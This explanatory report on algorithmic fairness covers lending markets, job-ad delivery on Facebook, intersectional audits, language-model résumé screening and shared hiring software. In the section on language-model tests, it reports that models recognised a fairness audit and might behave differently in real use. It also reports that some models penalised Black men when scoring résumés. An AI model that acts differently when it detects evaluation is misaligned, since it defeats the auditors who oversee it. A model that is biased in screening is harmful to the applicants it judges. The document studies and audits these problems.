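Take two lenders that both satisfy equal opportunity. One wrongly refuses a share β₁ of creditworthy people in each group, and the other wrongly refuses a share β₂. The correlation between their decisions can still differ between the groups, because equal opportunity places no limit on it. Call the two correlations ρ_A and ρ_B. By the formula for two lenders given earlier, the share of creditworthy people with no offer is:

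- Group A: β₁β₂ + ρ_Aσ₁σ₂
- Group B: β₁β₂ + ρ_Bσ₁σ₂

Each σ depends only on that lender's β, so it is the same for both groups. Subtracting one line from the other leaves:

gap = σ₁σ₂|ρ_A − ρ_B|

If both lenders wrongly refuse 20 percent of creditworthy applicants in each group, each σ is √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4, and their product is 0.16. Suppose the lenders use identical models for group A and independent models for group B. This could happen if both rely on the same credit bureau's file for group A, but each also has its own customers' account histories for group B. In group A the correlation is 1, so 0.04 + 0.16, or 20 percent, get no offer. In group B the correlation is 0, so only 4 percent get no offer, a gap of 16 percentage points. Among 1,000 creditworthy people in each group, 200 in group A and 40 in group B go without a loan, although an auditor at either lender would count 200 wrongful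 refusals in each group.

The gap would be 20 points if the two lenders never made mistakes about the same person in group B. In general, the largest possible gap between groups in a market with two fair lenders is min(β₁, β₂) − max(0, β₁ + β₂ − 1).

More competition can widen the gap. If n lenders each have the same rate β, with identical models for one group and independent models for the other, Gradwohl and colleagues show that it is β − βⁿ:

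| Lenders | Group A with no offer | Group B with no offer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 16 points |
| 3 | 20% | 0.8% | 19.2 points |
| 5 | 20% | 0.03% | nearly 20 points |

Each added lender gives members of group B another chance at a loan, but does nothing for group A, because all the lenders make the same mistakes about its members. Nobody in group A is worse off in the last row than in the first.

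These figures treat a borrower with five offers the same as a borrower with one. But a second offer may be worth having, for instance if the borrower can use it to bargain for a lower interest rate. Gradwohl and colleagues therefore also consider borrowers for whom having no offers is worth 0, having one is worth 1, and having two is worth k. The gap in expected value between the groups is then σ₁σ₂|(k − 2)(ρ_A − ρ_B)|. In the example with two lenders, 80 percent of group A get two offers and the rest get none, for an average value of 0.8k. In group B, 64 percent get two and 32 percent get one, for an average of 0.32 + 0.64k.

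If a second offer adds nothing (k = 1), group B is ahead by 0.96 to 0.80. If it is worth as much as the first (k = 2), the groups are equal. If it is worth twice as much as the first (k = 3), group A is ahead by 2.40 to 2.24. So a regulator has to decide what borrowers need from the market before it can tell which group is worse off. For most people who need one loan, k is probably well below 2.

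### Unequal access to lenders

The gap can also arise when the lenders' mistakes are completely independent. Lenders often serve different sets of borrowers, for example because one has branches only in cities. Let everyone have access to at least one of two lenders, and let γ be the share of a group with access to both. People with one lender get no offer with probability β, and people with two get none with probability β². The share of the group with no offer is therefore:

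(1 − γ)β + γβ² = β − γβ(1 − β)

The difference between the groups is β(1 − β)|γ_A − γ_B|. With β at 0.2, if 40 percent of group A and 90 percent of group B can use both lenders, 13.6 percent of creditworthy people in A get no offer, compared with 5.6 percent in B. If nobody in A and everybody in B could use both, the figures would be 20 and 4 percent, the same as with the shared model.

The same gap may therefore need different remedies. Persuading lenders to use different models would help where their mistakes coincide, but would not help people who can reach only one lender. Gradwohl and colleagues recommend auditing the whole market and regulating both correlation and overlap. They also report that their findings extend to demographic parity and to equalized odds, which adds to equal opportunity the requirement that undeserving members of each group have the same acceptance rate.

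### Corrections that backfire

Companies often adjust a finished model until it satisfies equal opportunity. Gradwohl and colleagues construct markets in which the gap between groups is zero before each lender makes this adjustment and positive afterwards. A simple case starts with two lenders that are unfair in opposite directions. Lender 1 accepts every creditworthy person in group A but refuses 40 percent of those in group B. Lender 2 does the reverse, so every creditworthy person gets an offer from at least one lender.

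Each lender then moves its cutoff scores so that it refuses 20 percent of creditworthy people in each group. If the lenders rank people in group A in the same order, they refuse the same 20 percent. If their rankings of group B are unrelated, only 4 percent of creditworthy people in that group are refused by both lenders.

| Group | Lender 1 refuses | Lender 2 refuses | No offer |
|---|---|---|---|
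| A, before correction | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| B, before correction | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| A, after correction | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B, after correction | 20% | 20% | 4% |

The corrections eliminated a 40-point disparity at each lender without changing the total number of wrongful refusals in either group. But before the corrections, each lender accepted the people the other refused, and applicants have now lost that protection.

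Gradwohl and colleagues tested whether this happens with real data, using records of about 890,000 loans from Lending Club, a US online lending platform. They trained classifiers to act as competing lenders and used borrowers' mortgage status in place of a protected attribute such as race. They compared the market's gap before and after correcting each lender. They report that correction often widened the gap, and when it did, often by a large factor.

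A regulator therefore can't assume that correcting each lender is harmless, but a gap that has grown by a large factor may still be small. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points is a fivefold increase, but it affects four more people in a thousand. The lenders were also simulated, and mortgage status may not behave like race or sex. The experiments show that the problem can arise with real borrowers' data, but they give little evidence of its size in an actual loan market.

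### Who sees a job advertisement?

Online advertising provides evidence from working markets, but advertisers compete differently from lenders. A second lender gives a borrower another chance at a loan. Only one ad fills each slot, so a second advertiser can keep a person from seeing the first advertiser's ad. Dwork and Ilvento's theorem on competing tasks covers this situation.

On Facebook, an auction decides which ad a user sees. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula by which its owner, Meta, ranks the competing ads:

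total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. An employer's ad can lose among women because competing ads are worth more there, or because Meta predicts that women are less likely to click on it. Suppose the employer bids $1 per click and Meta predicts that 1 percent of both men and women will click. Leaving quality aside, the ad is worth $10 per thousand views. If retailers' ads are worth $12 per thousand views by women and $8 by men, only men see the job ad. If retailers' ads are worth $8 for everyone but Meta predicts that only 0.7 percent of women will click on the job ad, it is worth $7 among women and again loses there.

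Only competition is clearly a harm of composition. The employer bids equally for everyone, the retailers want customers, and the auction favours the more valuable ad, so an auditor might find no fault in any of them. But if the platform's model makes wrong predictions about women, an auditor could find that fault by studying the platform alone.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found evidence of competition among advertisers. They ran a Facebook ad in 191 countries for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, aimed at all adults. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. Among people aged 35 to 44, it showed the ad to men 45 percent more often than to women.

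Lambrecht and Tucker checked several explanations for the skew. Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men (0.167 versus 0.131 percent), so the algorithm had not learned from this campaign that women were uninterested. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men. The skew was no larger in countries where women had less education or were less likely to be in the workforce. But Facebook's suggested bids were higher for women, especially at the ages where the skew was greatest. In data from an online retailer, women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to buy something, which may explain the higher bids.

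This explanation is consistent with the campaign paying almost the same for a click from either sex, about 12 cents. The advertiser had set the same maximum bid for everyone, and its average price doesn't include the expensive auctions it lost. Lambrecht and Tucker also ran similar campaigns on three other platforms, and men saw the ad more often on all of them. In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker says the same problem would affect ads for housing, insurance or shoes.

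This evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't see rival bids or Facebook's predictions. Women's higher click rate shows that a prediction of low interest would have been wrong, but Facebook may still have made it.

### Separating competition from prediction

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested the two causes separately. To test the effect of competition, they targeted one ad at one audience and changed only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. The people who saw it were more than 55 percent men at very low budgets and less than 45 percent men at high ones. This fits the explanation that women cost more to reach and that advertisers with smaller budgets lose the auctions for them.

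To test the effect of Facebook's predictions, the researchers held the budget constant and changed the ad. They took pictures likely to interest mostly men or mostly women and made them about 98 percent transparent, so that users saw only a white square. When the ads were open to all US users, those with hidden "male" pictures still reached an audience of about 60 percent men, compared with 45 percent for the "female" ones. Users can't have reacted differently to identical white squares, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the pictures and choosing the audience. In another test, the researchers swapped the visible pictures in two running ads. The audiences reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked.

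Prediction had a much larger effect than budget in these tests. Changing the budget moved the share of men by a little over 10 percentage points, while the audience was over 75 percent men for a bodybuilding ad and over 90 percent women for a cosmetics ad. Ali and colleagues chose those two ads as stereotypes, but they also found large skews in realistic job ads. With identical targeting, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male in the most extreme case, and ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 percent female. The higher price of reaching women can't explain both results, because it would push both audiences towards men.

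*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) tests whether differences in qualifications could explain a gender skew in who sees job ads. It pairs ads for jobs that require similar qualifications, at companies whose workforces have different shares of men and women, and runs them at the same time so that both face the same market. The audit found a gender skew on Facebook that qualifications could not justify, and found none on LinkedIn. A platform can apparently deliver job ads without this skew, although failing to detect one doesn't prove that LinkedIn has none.

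Similar patterns have led to rulings against Meta in Europe. The campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook showed mechanic job ads mostly to men and preschool teacher job ads mostly to women, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, as Dotto (2025) reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. In October 2025, France's Defender of Rights ruled that the system discriminated indirectly by sex. Meta rejected the French ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Here too, the ads skewed in opposite directions, which suggests that prediction contributed more to the skew than competition did.

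### Correcting the result without finding the cause

In a June 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System" for housing ads, and it later extended the system to job and credit ads. The system compares the people who see an ad with those who could have seen it, weighted by how many ads they usually see. If 40 percent of an ad's views go to men when the expected share is 50 percent, the variance is 10 percent. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the shares closer. It can therefore offset a skew from either cause without identifying the cause.

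Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test, using 36 pairs of ads and labelling one ad in each pair as housing to turn the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. But ads run with the system reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02 percent. In four of six comparisons using a hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less when the system was on. Philosophers and economists call narrowing a gap without helping the group that was behind "levelling down".

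The system's effect also depended on the ad's label. Without the system, 60 to 65 percent of the hair-product ad's audience was Black. With it, the figure was 43 to 44 percent when the researchers labelled the ad as housing, which was close to their estimate of the expected share. It was 55 to 60 percent when they labelled the ad as employment or credit. The settlement requires Meta to meet targets only for housing.

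Even those targets allow unequal access, because they count views instead of people. Imana and colleagues point out that an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance by sex. Meta can also meet the targets while exceeding the 10 percent limit on race for 19 percent of larger housing ads. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 78.9 percent of all views, so a rule that covers most ads may cover only a minority of views. Court oversight of the settlement was due to last until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department.

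Advertisers can also run a separate campaign for each group, with its own budget, so that money meant for women isn't spent showing the ad to men. In tests by Imana and colleagues, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. Corpus and Koenecke (*Into the Unknown*, 2026) tried a version of this with a US state agency that used Google ads to offer help to small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but between April and November 2024 its ads had gone disproportionately to users whom Google classed as male.

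An ordinary split by sex would have missed everyone whose sex Google doesn't infer, since advertisers can't target that group directly. Corpus and Koenecke cite research indicating that these users are more likely to be poor or non-binary. Their version therefore includes these users alongside the campaigns aimed at men and women. It reduced the skew, and it cost less than a stricter demographic split but more than ignoring sex.

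An employer generally couldn't copy the agency, because US advertisers may not target job, housing or credit ads by sex. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, the platform rejected the ad. They suggest that platforms could instead offer to distribute an ad equally among groups.

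## Why do audits of one attribute at a time miss some people?

A platform can show a job advertisement equally to men and women, and equally to Black and white users, yet show it to hardly any Black women. US courts faced this kind of problem long before employers used hiring software.

### Black women at General Motors

In 1975 five Black women sued General Motors over layoffs at its assembly plant in St. Louis. The Eighth Circuit's ruling on their appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), gives the facts, which were largely undisputed. Before 1970 the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. None of the women making car seats were Black. Between 1970 and 1973 the plant hired 154 Black women, 137 of them in the last year. Then a recession came, and GM's agreement with the union required it to lay off the newest workers first. In January 1974 the plant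 went from 8,561 workers to 6,378, keeping about three-quarters of its workforce. The janitor was the only Black woman production worker who kept her job.

The Black women who sued General Motors first lost in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. The judge rejected the sex claim partly because GM had hired women, all of them white, for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so he reasoned that the seniority system could not perpetuate past discrimination against women. He thought the race claim was viable but wanted to merge it with another race case against GM, and he dismissed it when the judge in that case refused. He would not hear a claim that combined race and sex because he thought it would create a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended.

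The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept this reasoning. After two new Supreme Court opinions, it upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent the rest back to the lower court.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who made the case famous, argued in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) that the trial court had defined sex discrimination by what happens to white women and race discrimination by what happens to Black men. Under those definitions, Black women were protected only where their experience matched that of one of the other two groups. Merging the race claims from the two cases would not have solved this. The plaintiffs in the other case won in part, but the court there never examined the seniority system.

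According to Crenshaw, Black women sometimes face the same discrimination as white women or as Black men, sometimes face the combined effects of both, and sometimes face discrimination specifically as Black women. Separate audits by race and sex can miss the last two patterns.

### Two perfect ratios

Suppose 400 people apply to one employer, 100 from each combination of race and sex, and the employer selects this many:

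| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| White | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Both races | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

An auditor who compares Black with white applicants finds an impact ratio of 1, and so does one who compares women with men. But the employer selects Black women at a third of the rate of Black men (20/60 = 0.33), far below the four-fifths line, and selects white men at the same low rate as Black women.

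Few employers would produce such a symmetrical pattern, but more ordinary patterns also pass single-attribute audits. If the employer selects 60 white men, 52 white women, 52 Black men and 44 Black women, the ratio is 0.86 by race and 0.86 by sex, so both pass. The ratio of Black women to white men is 0.73, which fails because Black women face both disadvantages, each tolerable on its own.

Audits of one attribute at a time can also miss a small group that belongs to two larger ones. Suppose 380 white men, 380 white women, 380 Black men and 20 Black women apply, and the employer selects none of the Black women and half of everyone else. The selection rate for women is then 0.95 times the rate for men, and the rate for Black applicants is 0.95 times the rate for white applicants. Excluding every Black woman lowers each ratio by only 0.05 because Black women make up a twentieth of the women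 and a twentieth of the Black applicants.

This can happen with a single decision, unlike the harms that arise across several hiring stages or lenders. A more detailed audit of the same employer would find the gap, so under the definition given earlier it is a fault in one component rather than a harm of composition.

### Where the two problems meet

The distinction is less clear when a second organisation's decisions create the subgroup. Dwork and Ilvento point out that an employer who checks parity by race and by sex may not notice unfair treatment of parents of a particular race and sex, and that competition between tasks makes this worse. In their example, an employer restores balance between men and women, but mothers still never see its advertisement.

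Take 1,000 men and 1,000 women who are equally suited to a job. Of the women, 400 are mothers. A shop selling baby clothes outbids the employer for every mother and for nobody else. The employer starts by bidding for 30 percent of people, notices that women see its ad less often, and raises its bidding for women to 50 percent:

| | Men who see the ad | Women without children | Mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
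| Before the correction | 300 of 1,000 | 180 of 600 | 0 of 400 |
| After the correction | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 600 | 0 of 400 |

The ratio for women rises from 0.6 to 1. But the correction helps only women without children, who now see the ad more often than men do, while mothers see it no more often than before. A system that balances audiences by sex, like the one Meta built for housing ads, could in principle reach its target in the same way.

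Neither company has done anything obviously wrong. The shop has a good reason to target mothers, and the employer has equalised access by sex. Checking race and sex together would not help the employer find the problem, because the relevant attribute is parenthood, which Dwork and Ilvento note the law may bar employers from collecting. A test of individual fairness would detect the problem, since two equally qualified women have chances of 50 percent and zero, but someone would have to run it across both advertisers.

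### Searching for subgroups that nobody listed

If an auditor doesn't know in advance which subgroup to check, one option is to check a very large number of them. Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu took this approach in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018). They fix a family of subgroups, such as every group that a short description can pick out, and measure each one like this:

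unfairness = (subgroup's share of all applicants) × |subgroup's selection rate − overall selection rate|

The classifier passes if no subgroup in the family scores above a chosen limit. In the table of 400 applicants, Black women score 0.25 × 0.20, or 0.05, which means that 20 more of them (0.05 × 400) would have to be selected to bring them up to the average. Women as a whole and Black applicants as a whole both score zero.

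An auditor can check every combination of race and sex, but not every combination of twenty facts on an application form, because there are too many subgroups. If each attribute has two values, a subgroup's description can include either value or omit the attribute. Two attributes therefore give 9 descriptions, including the one that covers everybody. Ten attributes give 59,049, and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

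A cleverer search doesn't solve this in general. An auditor who finds a badly treated subgroup has also found a rule that helps to predict refusals. In the table, guessing that any Black woman will be refused is right 80 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the same guess about any applicant. Kearns and colleagues proved that the reverse is also true, so finding unfair subgroups is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the machine learning problem of finding a rule that does slightly better than guessing on data that no rule fits perfectly. Even for simple descriptions joined by "and", this problem is NP-hard when the answer must be a description of the same kind. That means no fast method can solve every instance unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

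Ordinary hiring records may be practical to search even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues turned the audit into a repeated game. One program proposes a classifier, another uses standard regression methods to look for the subgroup that the classifier treats worst, and the first adjusts. The final decisions come from a random mixture of the proposed classifiers. Anyone can verify a badly treated subgroup by counting once the search finds it, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

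#### Correcting scores group by group

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum applied a related idea to predictions in *Multicalibration* (2018). A lender's scores are calibrated if, among people given a 70 percent chance of repaying, about 70 percent do repay. Scores are multicalibrated if this also holds, within a small tolerance, inside every subgroup on a long and overlapping list. The algorithm works as follows:

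1. Start with any scores, for example 0.5 for everybody.
2. Within each subgroup, put people with nearly the same score together.
3. For each resulting set that is large enough to measure, compare the average score with the share who actually repaid.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, move everyone's score in that set by the difference, without going below 0 or above 1.
5. Repeat until no set needs correcting.

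Suppose a lender gives 1,000 people a score of 0.7, meaning a predicted 70 percent chance of repayment, and 250 of them come from each combination of race and sex. 80 percent of the Black women and white men repay, as do 60 percent of the Black men and white women. The score is right for Black people, white people, men and women, since 70 percent of each group repay, but it is 10 percentage points off for all four combinations. An algorithm that corrects scores for each group on a list can fix this if the list includes Black women as well as those four broader groups. It raises Black women's scores to 0.8. The only women still at 0.7 are then white women, so it lowers their scores to 0.6, and it corrects the men's scores in the same way.

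The process must stop because every correction makes the scores more accurate. Shifting the scores of a set that contains a share s of all people by an amount δ reduces the average squared error by at least sδ². If every score starts at 0.5, the average squared error starts at 0.25, so there can be at most 0.25/(sδ²) corrections. If the lender ignores sets below 1 percent of the population and errors of up to 5 points, the limit is 10,000 corrections. But finding the next set to correct is as hard in the worst case as finding an unfair subgroup.

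Accurate scores don't produce equal approval rates. If the lender in the example approves only people who score above 0.75, it approves nobody before the correction. After the correction, it approves every Black woman and every white man in this set and refuses everyone else. Multicalibration protects people from wrong predictions about their subgroup, but it doesn't settle whether the lender should act on correct ones. Lenders also usually learn about repayment only from their borrowers, so the records needed for the correction may be scarcest for the groups they have refused most.

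### How quickly the numbers run out

Both methods leave out small subgroups for a statistical reason. Suppose 1,000 people apply to an employer, which selects half of the 400 white men among them. Its underlying selection rate for another group is 37.5 percent, an impact ratio of 0.75. An auditor uses the significance test described earlier. The next table assumes that half the applicants are women, 12 percent are Black, 20 percent are over 50 and 10 percent have a disability, and that these attributes are independent of one another.

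| Group | Number in 1,000 applicants | Chance of detecting the gap | Applicants needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 | 97% | about 550 |
| Black women | 60 | 46% | about 2,300 |
| Black women over 50 | 12 | 14% | about 10,000 |
| Black women over 50 with a disability | 1 | almost none | about 98,000 |

The disadvantage is the same size in every row. An audit of Black women at this employer would miss it more often than not, and a finding of "no significant difference" would provide almost no evidence about the last two groups.

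Checking many subgroups makes the problem worse. An auditor who runs 100 tests at the usual threshold should expect about five false alarms, even if the employer is perfectly fair. The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. If the auditor corrects for testing twelve subgroups, the chance of detecting the gap for Black women falls from 46 percent to about 16 percent.

Courts have rejected discrimination claims partly because the plaintiff's group was small. Crenshaw describes *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), in which a Black woman challenged her employer's promotions. She had evidence of a large gap between men and women, but the court would not let her represent white women because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, so she could use only statistics on Black women. The court observed that promoting just two of them to supervisor would have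 produced the expected share, and it found that the employer had no case to answer. Crenshaw notes that the sample was so small that Moore could not have shown disparate impact even if she had proved that qualified Black women were available.

Testing whether a racial gap differs between men and women is even harder, because the auditor has to estimate the gap separately for each sex, using half the data each time, and subtract one from the other. With four groups of equal size, the standard error is twice that of the overall racial gap, so the auditor needs four times as many people to get the same precision.

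### Tests of language models

Researchers who test a language model can escape the shortage of people, because they can write as many fictitious applications as they like and change only the name. One of the largest such experiments on race and sex together is by Jiafu An, Difang Huang, Chen Lin and Mingzhu Tai, who summarised it in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They generated about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and had five models score them from 0 to 100. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the differences from white men were:

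| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.22 |
| Black | −0.30 | +0.38 |

If the four groups are the same size, Black applicants average only 0.07 points less than white applicants. An audit by race alone would show almost no gap, because a penalty for Black men and an advantage for Black women nearly cancel out. The researchers report that all five models favoured women and that most penalised Black men.

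These effects are small. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, the differences would raise Black women's chances by 1.7 percentage points and lower Black men's by 1.4. With about 35 percent of white men advancing, Black men would advance at about 0.92 times the rate of Black women, well above the four-fifths threshold. The experiment is good evidence of a pattern that single-attribute audits hide, but not of one large enough to violate the four-fifths rule.

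Other studies from the same period partly support this. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100 percent of cases. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared six race and sex groups with résumés that had no name, and found that the direction of the effects varied with the model and the job. One model marked down only Black men for a human-resources job, by 1.3 standard deviations, but this effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Some models also gave near-identical scores to repeated applications, which inflated the largest effects in the study.

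The direction of bias also seems to have changed as developers released new models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked fourteen models whether to call back candidates for real job postings, using 24,024 matched pairs per model to test race. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. Most later models also favoured women.

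GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points in this test, although it gave women higher scores in the experiment by An and colleagues. So the same family of models can look biased in opposite directions, depending on whether a researcher asks for a score or a yes-or-no decision. Gao and colleagues created candidates for all four combinations of race and sex but reported the race and sex gaps separately, so readers can't tell from the published averages whether Black men share the advantage found for Black names.

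Two other studies from 2026 tested combinations of attributes and found that this added little to auditing them one at a time. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. The male version got the higher average estimate from every model and within every group, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent overall. An audit by sex alone would have found this gap. A good part of the gap came from differences in wording, such as calling men "decisive" and women "empathetic". Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

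In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small models play job seekers of different races and sexes and rate their interest in a job. Advertisements that stressed "seamless cultural fit" and similar qualities put off the Black characters most, but women and men gave almost identical ratings (6.80 and 6.78 out of 10). The researchers found no sign that sex changed the effect of race. The study measured how models portray applicants, which may have little to do with how they select them.

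In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report the strongest contrary evidence on recent models. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race or sex was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. For hiring scores, the design could reliably detect a gap of 0.05 standard deviations between Black and white names. It was much less sensitive for rankings, with a limit of 0.22 in the main hiring sample.

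Vohra and Ravikiran used names covering every combination of race and sex but tested the two attributes separately. Their result therefore doesn't rule out opposite effects that cancel, like those An and colleagues found. Testing for this pattern with the same data would roughly double the smallest effect they could detect. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models always ranked identical applications as tied and, when asked, usually described the exercise as a fairness test. A model that can detect an audit may behave differently when a real employer uses it.

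These studies make it fairly likely that some older models penalised Black men, but they don't settle whether current models do. The experiment that crossed race and sex most thoroughly used models that developers have since replaced, and the experiment with the newest models has no published results for race and sex combined. Reanalysing the existing answers would take little work and would reduce this uncertainty.

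### Which subgroups should count?

The judge in *DeGraffenreid* worried that if Black women could sue as a class, the "mathematical principles of permutation and combination" would generate new protected classes without limit. The worry had some basis, given the 3.5 billion descriptions that twenty attributes produce. With enough subgroups, one of them will do badly at any employer by chance, and a company could never be sure that it had complied.

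But race and sex alone produce a short list of combinations, and New York City's hiring rules already require impact ratios for them. Crenshaw also pointed out that courts had not applied the objection to combined claims consistently. A white man who alleges reverse discrimination is also combining race and sex, because he does not claim that the employer mistreats white women or Black men. She had found no case in which a court rejected such a claim for combining the two. Some courts, including the Fifth Circuit in 1980, had also accepted combined claims from Black women.

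There are at least three defensible ways to choose which groups to audit. A legislature can name the attributes, which gives employers a clear duty but leaves out mothers in the advertising example if parenthood isn't on the list. A statistician can cover every subgroup that is simple to describe and large enough to measure, as Kearns and colleagues do. This needs no judgement about history or social standing, so it gives an arbitrary group, such as left-handed applicants born in March, the same protection as Black women. Or auditors can start with groups that have a record of exclusion, which is closest to Crenshaw's approach and to what Dwork and Ilvento mean by a "socially meaningful" subgroup. People will then argue about which groups qualify. Keita and colleagues added Arab candidates because most earlier tests had left them out, but their own design has no non-binary or Pacific Islander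 candidates.

The statistical approach gives less weight to small groups because it multiplies the gap between a group's selection rate and the overall rate by the group's share of applicants. If an employer selects 40 percent of applicants overall and nobody from a group that makes up 1 percent of them, that group's unfairness score is 0.01 × 0.40, or 0.004. A limit of 0.01 would allow it. A tighter limit could flag this result, but the result could also occur by chance. In a pool of 1,000 applicants, the group has ten members, and an employer that selected 40 percent of applicants at random would reject all ten about once in 165 times.

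An auditor can test small groups more reliably by naming them in advance for a stated reason, which keeps the number of tests low, and by combining several years of records for the same job. Combining records from different jobs is riskier because it can hide adverse impact in some of them. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes a vendor whose recommendations showed no adverse impact when pooled, although many of its positions did when examined separately. For a group with only a dozen applicants, even several years of records may be inconclusive, and the auditor would have to examine individual decisions or test the software with matched applications.

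## Does shared software get the same people refused everywhere?

An audit of every subgroup can still miss people whom every employer turns down, because they may share none of the attributes the audit lists. Kleinberg and Raghavan, who introduced the idea of algorithmic monoculture, mainly asked whether it makes employers' decisions worse. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues examined how it affects the people being judged. Their "component-sharing hypothesis" is that organisations that build their systems from the same parts, such as training data or a base model, will tend to fail the same people.

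They tested it with German credit records and US census data, comparing models trained on the same records with models that each learned from their own records from the same source. The error rates were nearly identical, but the models that shared records generally failed the same people more often. In the census data, this clustering was clear for individuals and barely visible for racial groups. Sharing a base model gave mixed results. Image classifiers built on one large pre-trained model failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch, which was the opposite of the prediction.

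Toups, Bommasani and colleagues examined commercial products in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). On one set of spoken digits, systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google made mistakes on 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 percent of recordings. If the mistakes were independent, all three systems would fail on 2.7 percent of recordings, but they failed together on 12.9 percent. In all eleven datasets they examined, the researchers found more shared failures than independent mistakes would produce. When one company improved its system, on average only 10 percent of the improvement came on cases that the other systems also failed, although such cases made up 27 percent of the possible improvements.

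### One vendor and 156 employers

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied people looking for work, using records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. They show how one vendor's algorithms treated the same person at different employers.

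Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5. On average, 41.8 percent of applications received no recommendation. Pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. Someone who applied to several clients therefore usually faced several models, which often used results from the same session of games.

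The study counts "not recommended" as a rejection. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, far too many for recruiters to read, so most applicants who weren't recommended were probably rejected. But the researchers couldn't see what employers did next, and some clients sorted applicants into more than two tiers.

### How often would chance do this?

Suppose every applicant has a 41.8 percent chance of rejection at each position, and the decisions are independent. The chance that someone who applies to ten positions fails at all of them is:

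0.418^10 ≈ 0.00016, or about 1 in 6,100

In the pymetrics data, 4 percent of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, or about 21 people, received no recommendation. The calculation predicts fewer than one. Because the group is small, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6 to 6 percent, but even the low end is far above chance. The evidence is firmer for the 35,712 people who applied to four positions. About 10 percent of them received no recommendation, compared with 3 percent in the same calculation.

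The study's baseline assumes independent decisions and uses the actual rejection rate at each position, so strict employers alone can't explain an excess of applicants rejected everywhere they applied. The observed rate of such rejections was still higher than the baseline for every number of applications examined. The comparison covers only a minority of applicants, since 84 percent applied to a single position.

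The people who failed everywhere may have applied for the wrong jobs. To test this, the researchers asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939. None failed with every model, and the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models, or about 11 percent.

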